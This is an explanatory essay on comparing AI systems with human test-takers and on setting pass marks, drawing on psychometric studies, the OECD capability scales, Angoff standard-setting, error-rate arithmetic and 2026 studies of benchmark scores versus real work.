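If school tests measured students and models in the same way, the items that students find hard should also be hard for a model of similar ability. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) checked this with 18 open-weight models and two sets of multiple-choice items. One set had 549 NAEP items (252 on reading, 204 on American history and 93 on economics). The other had 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English.

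The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four answer options, averaged over four orderings of the options. Students' answers were spread across the options much more evenly than large models' probabilities, so the researchers flattened each model's probabilities to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment to the same data they used for the comparison, which gave the models the best possible chance of resembling the students.

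They then made three comparisons:

- **Choice of option.** They compared the models' probabilities with the share of students who chose each option. Hardly any model matched the students better than a simple rule that gave the right option the same probability on every item and split the rest equally among the wrong ones. The exceptions were a few very large models on the easiest Cambridge items. The models were therefore poor at predicting which wrong answers would tempt students.
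- **Difficulty.** They correlated each model's probability of the right answer with the share of students who got the item right. The best results were on the easiest Cambridge items, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Even 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in difficulty.
- **An average pupil's chances.** NAEP's item response model adds a floor c for guessing to the two-parameter model. At θ = 0, the chance of a correct answer is c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(ab)). The models' probabilities correlated weakly with this value. On some history items for fourth-graders, the correlation was significantly negative, so models were more confident on items that pupils found harder.

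The models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled the students'. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that test makers shouldn't use such models in place of students in a pilot, at least without first training them on students' answers.

The study is evidence against invariance, though not a complete test of it. Large models solved most of the items, which leaves little variation in difficulty to correlate with the students' results. But smaller models, which made more mistakes, matched the students no better. Descriptions replaced the pictures in some history and economics items, which may partly explain why results were better for reading. The models date from around 2024 and had to choose an option without reasoning first, so the correlations may be different for current systems.

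### Scales based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to solve a different problem, which is that "human level" can refer to students on one benchmark and to experts on another. They propose measuring every item against the whole world's population. An item's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of people who would solve it and B is the base of the scale. If 2% would succeed and B is 10, the level is −log₁₀(0.02) ≈ 1.7. Each further level then means that a tenth as many people succeed, so level 5 corresponds to one person in 100,000.

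Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world, so the method relies on language models to estimate p:

1. Collect items with known human success rates from PISA, TIMSS (an international survey of school mathematics and science), two reasoning tests called ICAR and UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that British and American adults have answered.
2. Have a language model rate how much each item demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as comprehension and logical reasoning.
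3. Tell a language model who took the test and how many succeeded, and ask what share of the world's population would succeed. It should allow for age, schooling, forgetting and health.
4. Convert the estimated share into a level.
5. Fit a line for each broad ability between the rated demand and this level, and calculate the base from its slope.

One PISA item requires students to calculate a man's walking speed from a formula about his footprints. In the PISA sample, 19% succeeded, which would put the item at level 0.72 if B is 10. If the language model estimated that 8% of the world's population would succeed, the level would be 1.1.

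Romero and colleagues found that a single base doesn't suit all abilities. The last column below follows from their fitted bases:

| Ability | Fitted base | Fall in the share of people who succeed, from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 17.19 | about 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.70 | about 2,000-fold |
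| Knowledge | 5.08 | about 670-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | about 9-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | about 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | about 2.5-fold |

On the original scales, a model at level 4 for both comprehension and attention would therefore not be equally far ahead of people in both. The bases are uncertain because each line is fitted to at most five averages. The slope for social reasoning was negative, probably because there were too few hard items.

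For validation, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked them to predict the rates for everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

Using the subgroup's own rate without adjustment gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The language models clearly reduced the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS three of the five did worse than no adjustment. Their TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. This comparison is rough because the unadjusted figures are averages over countries.

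The failures on TIMSS were also uneven. The average correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this difference as an effect of cultural distance and see its regularity as a strength of the method. But the difference is a serious weakness in a scale that is supposed to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

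Even perfect results on these tests wouldn't validate the final step. The researchers could check their predictions for the subgroups because every subgroup belonged to a sample that had taken the test. They can't check predictions for the world's population, which includes small children and adults who left school decades ago. The same error in the success rate also changes the level more for hard items. If the true success rate is 10%, the item is at level 1, but an error of 8.7 points could put it between about 0.7 and 1.9.

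There are also few items to use. Romero and colleagues used only released PISA items that can be solved without pictures, which left 12 in mathematics, 32 in reading and 20 in science. They date the items to 2009 but cite the technical report for PISA 2006, published in 2009, so the survey year is unclear. Twelve mathematics items can't represent PISA's framework, and removing pictures is a particular problem for a scale of spatial reasoning. An item that one person in 100,000 can solve is also of no use in a school survey, so these surveys provide almost no data at the levels where the strongest models need testing.

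The choice of norm group also complicates the comparison. Romero and colleagues note that "human level" may be easier to reach when the population includes babies and people with cognitive decline. A law firm wants to know how a model compares with lawyers, and would learn little from a comparison with everyone alive.

The researchers defend their approach by comparing it to a unit of length based on the average human foot, which can measure other objects once everyone agrees on it. The approach works for abilities only if items that are equally hard for people are also about equally hard for models. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that error rates for people and models rise together on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. The weak correlations on NAEP items suggest that the relationship is much looser in some school subjects.

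### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

*From PISA to AI* (OECD, 2025) notes that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like the OECD's PISA, and asks whether AI can also manage a classroom of rowdy children or negotiate a contract. The OECD's project team wants to lay the groundwork for a set of AI assessments that it calls "a PISA for AI".

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that existing human assessments, such as school tests, are useful mainly for inspiring new tests designed for AI. So far the OECD has published nine scales, which cover abilities from language and creativity to handling objects. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). Experts assign current systems to a level using benchmarks, competitions and other evidence, and use their own judgment where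 suitable tests don't exist.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the first ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024. It places those systems at level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation and robotics. These ratings are now out of date, since they predate nearly all of the rise in FrontierMath scores.

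The levels are also hard to compare across scales. Some scales use average people as the standard and others use experts. The OECD acknowledges that all the ratings fell at levels 2 and 3 partly because it built the scales with past achievements at the bottom and remaining problems at the top. The scales also differ on when AI should overcome hallucination. The knowledge scale places this at level 5, while the metacognition scale requires AI to evaluate its own knowledge critically by level 3. A rating of 3 on two scales therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to human performance on both.

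The OECD planned to publish its first update in early 2026. On Futurium, a European Commission website, the team said its priorities for the year were keeping the indicators current and linking them to jobs. The work on jobs led to *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 working paper that compares AI capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. It finds that the gap between them is smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in jobs that require contextual judgment and responsibility.

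The updated ratings do not seem to have appeared. When the OECD released the indicators in June 2025, it called them a beta version and said a full version would follow once it had received feedback and developed an updating procedure. OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* lists publications up to 17 November 2026, including work on computing power and AI agents, but apparently no new ratings. Anyone using the exposure measure should therefore check how old its ratings are. The new tests are further off, since the OECD planned to discuss which abilities need them at a workshop in 2026 and start developing them in 2027.

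## Setting a pass mark and checking scores against results in use

Even after a sound comparison with lawyers, the law firm must decide whether a model that writes acceptable summaries of, say, 88% of the test judgments is good enough to use. Test developers call the lowest score that is good enough a cut score, or pass mark. It depends on how much bad work the firm can tolerate, so a statistical formula alone can't set it. Testing programmes have methods for turning experts' opinions into a pass mark.

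### The Angoff method

One of the most common methods takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. In its usual modern form it has six steps:

1. The exam board recruits a panel of people who know both the job and the candidates.
2. The panel agrees on a description of the barely qualified candidate, who can just do the job acceptably.
3. For each item, every expert estimates how many of 100 such candidates would succeed.
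4. The board adds up each expert's estimates, which gives the score that expert expects from a barely qualified candidate, and averages the results.
5. The experts discuss their differences, see how real candidates did on the items, and revise their estimates.
6. The board adopts the final average, sometimes after a small adjustment for measurement error.

Suppose three of the firm's lawyers do this for a trainee who is only just ready to write summaries:

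| Judgment | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short contract appeal | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Ruling limited to recent contracts | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Long judgment with three separate opinions | 60 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| Tax appeal with many exceptions | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The averages add up to 2.8 acceptable summaries out of four, so the pass mark is 70%. The lawyers' own marks are close, at 71%, 69% and 70%, but the lawyers differ widely over the third judgment and should discuss that difference in step 5.

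Step 3 is hard even for experienced panels. NAEP set its achievement levels with a version of the method, and in 1993 a National Academy of Education panel objected that the method requires judgments that experts can hardly make.

### The barely qualified model

A lawyer who has supervised twenty trainees has some idea of what a weak but acceptable trainee gets wrong, but nobody has similar experience with barely qualified models. Items that are hard for people may also be easy for models, so a model that is only just good enough overall might handle the tax appeal perfectly and misreport the short contract case.

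The firm could keep the trainee as its standard. A model that scores 70% would then have produced as many acceptable summaries as a barely qualified trainee, but it might not do things the firm takes for granted in a trainee, such as asking for a missing page.

It is safer to judge real work than an imaginary worker. The firm could run twenty systems of varying quality on the test and have lawyers read a sample of each system's summaries without seeing its score. The lawyers then say whether they would let each system do this work, and the firm sets the pass mark at the score where they approve about half of the systems. This needs some systems that the lawyers would approve and some that they would reject, so the firm may have to include older or smaller models.

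Measuring how often people's work passes also helps in setting a pass mark. In METR's study of software fixes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted, so the people who wrote those fixes would have failed a pass mark of 90%.

A saturated test may still be enough for a pass-or-fail decision. If the leading models all score between 96% and 98%, the test can show that they all clear a 90% pass mark, even though it can't rank them.

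### How often the decision is wrong

Suppose the firm sets the mark at 90% and tests a system on 200 judgments, so the system needs 180 successes to pass. If its true success rate, over all the judgments it could meet, is 88%, it will succeed on 176 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 4.6. The pass mark is less than one standard deviation above that average, and the system will pass 22.7% of the time. A system with a true rate of 92% will fail 12.2% of the time.

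With 1,000 judgments, the weaker system would pass less than 3% of the time. Retakes raise the chance of a pass. If a vendor can submit five versions of the weaker system, each scored on a fresh test of 200 judgments, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%.

The best mark depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose half of the systems on offer have a true rate of 88% and half have 92%, and the firm wants only the second kind:

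| Cost of accepting a weak system | Cheapest mark | Weak systems that pass | Good systems that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the cost of rejecting a good one | 88.5% | 47% | 3% |
| The same | 90.5% | 16% | 18% |
| Five times as much | 92% | 5% | 43% |

The firm can set a low pass mark if lawyers check every summary anyway, because a weak system would mostly waste their time. If they rely on the summaries unchecked, the firm needs a high mark, even though it will reject many good systems. Adding test judgments reduces both the chance of passing a weak system and the chance of rejecting a good one, while moving the mark reduces one and increases the other.

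### Rare, severe failures

An average counts every failure equally. Suppose one system fails on 12 of the 200 judgments, each time by leaving out a minor point, and another fails on 6 but invents a precedent in two of them. The second scores higher (97% against 94%), but a lawyer who cited one of those precedents in court could face sanctions. The firm therefore needs a separate rule, such as failing any system that invents a precedent, whatever its average.

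Two hundred judgments are too few to enforce that rule. A system that invents a precedent in 1% of its summaries would produce 200 summaries with no invented precedents 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, if a fault never appears in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 summaries. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the firm would need about 3,000 summaries with no invented precedents.

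Grading 3,000 summaries in full would be very expensive, but software can look up whether each cited case exists. The firm can also choose judgments likely to provoke the fault, although the results won't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. Even 3,000 summaries without the fault leave some risk, so the lookup should keep running once the system is in use.

### Predictive validity

A pass mark is useful only if systems above it do better work than systems below it. Test developers check this by measuring a test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict later results. A university, for example, might compare students' admission scores with their grades a year later.

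The law firm could test ten systems in January, then randomly assign them real judgments to summarize until June. Lawyers who don't know the test scores would record how many summaries needed a serious correction. Without random assignment, the best system might get the hardest cases and look worse than it is.

With so few systems, the correlation between scores and later results is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.6 across eight systems has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The firm will also want to use only the systems that passed, and the correlation among them will be lower because their scores are close together. If the correlation is 0.6 across all systems, and the spread of scores is only 40% as large among those that passed, their correlation is about 0.29. Near the ceiling of a saturated benchmark, a score can seem useless for forecasting even though it would still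 identify a bad system. Including a few weaker systems, with lawyers checking all their work, gives a fairer result.

### Teaching quality and what pupils learn

An easily measured result may also be a poor substitute for the one that matters. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested this with recorded mathematics lessons from a study of roughly 350 American fourth- and fifth-grade teachers. They gave transcripts to 16 language models, using three kinds of prompt, and asked them to rate qualities such as how well the teacher deals with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video.

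The outcome was each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much more the pupils learned over the year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. Hardy and Kim compared rankings of lessons using Kendall's τ. For the four qualities in the main analysis, the experts' ratings had a τ of only 0.02 to 0.12 with the value-added scores. Ignoring ties, this means that in 51 to 56% of pairs of lessons, the higher-rated lesson belonged to the teacher with the higher value-added score, while chance would give 50%.

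The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the experts'. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match pupils' learning correspondingly better, and many of these models' ratings were more negatively related to it. Giving more weight to models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge didn't improve the match with learning, and often made it worse. The same was true of keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed.

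The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in the models' errors. About another third came from models and prompts doing better on some lessons than on others. Nobody could take advantage of those differences without knowing in advance which lessons each model and prompt did better on.

These results are weaker evidence against the models than they first appear. If experts who watched the lesson can barely predict a year's learning from part of it, a model reading a transcript can't be expected to do much better. Value-added scores are also noisy, some of the models date from the GPT-3.5 generation, and the study covers only mathematics in two American school grades. It tested models as judges of teaching, so it doesn't show how much pupils would learn from being taught by one. It does show that agreement with experts is not enough to establish that a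 rating predicts learning.

### Benchmark scores and results at work

In software, the outcome is easier to observe. In METR's study of code fixes, for example, passing the automated tests was only weak evidence that maintainers would accept a fix.

AI companies have begun to publish results from using AI in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, so no single benchmark score could forecast both of the results reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026): the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

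Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such office results with forecasts from benchmarks, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

Part of this gap may come from the method, because Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and staff don't give their agents a random sample of tasks. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. If so, dividing every forecast by a constant such as 33 won't reliably correct the overestimate, and last summer's correction would already be too small.

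Benchmarks may be better at predicting which of two models will help more. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A benchmark that ranks Fable 5 higher would have correctly predicted which group did better, but not by how much. Two models and one task are too few to establish a correlation between benchmark scores and how much models help, but the same design with ten models and many tasks could.

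### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Making a program run faster is a verifiable task, because a computer can measure success. Choosing a research question is open-ended, and experts may need months to tell whether the choice was good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on the two kinds of task. If they are right, scores on verifiable benchmarks will increasingly overstate how well models do on open-ended tasks.

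Reinforcement learning may explain this. It trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm.

Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on an experiment that all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

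The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

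The authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to questions they had studied for months. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Even so, bias alone probably doesn't explain grades this low.

A November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports a similar weakness. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

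However, agents sometimes complete long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The task was long, but its goal was clear, and Apple's acceptance of the app showed that the agent had reached it.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) objects that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. In one benchmark, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd concludes that AI is only a couple of years behind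 on tasks that are hard to verify.

Todd's evidence covers several years, but it comes from benchmarks, which need some way to score answers, so it leaves out the tasks that are hardest to check. Kirgis and colleagues chose open-ended tasks and found a gap, but they measured at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether the gap is growing.

Even with repeated measurements, whether the gap between two kinds of task grows or shrinks can depend on the scale. Suppose success rises from 50% to 80% on verifiable tasks and from 2% to 10% on open-ended ones. The gap grows from 48 to 70 percentage points. But it shrinks when measured as a ratio of odds, because the odds of success quadruple on the verifiable tasks and rise more than fivefold on the open-ended ones. Researchers would have to choose the scale before seeing the results.

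A direct test would give several generations of models both verifiable and open-ended tasks, matched for subject and for how long they take people. Without matching for time, length alone might explain the failures, since open-ended tasks also tend to be longer. Researchers could also give some agents an automatic check on their work and withhold it from others doing the same task. They could then use each generation's scores on verifiable tasks to forecast its open-ended results before collecting them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the forecasts should be too high by a growing margin, whereas if Todd is right, open-ended results should keep following verifiable ones with a lag of a couple of years.

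Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models. Each round will need more than two papers, because an agent whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would still have both rejected one time in four.
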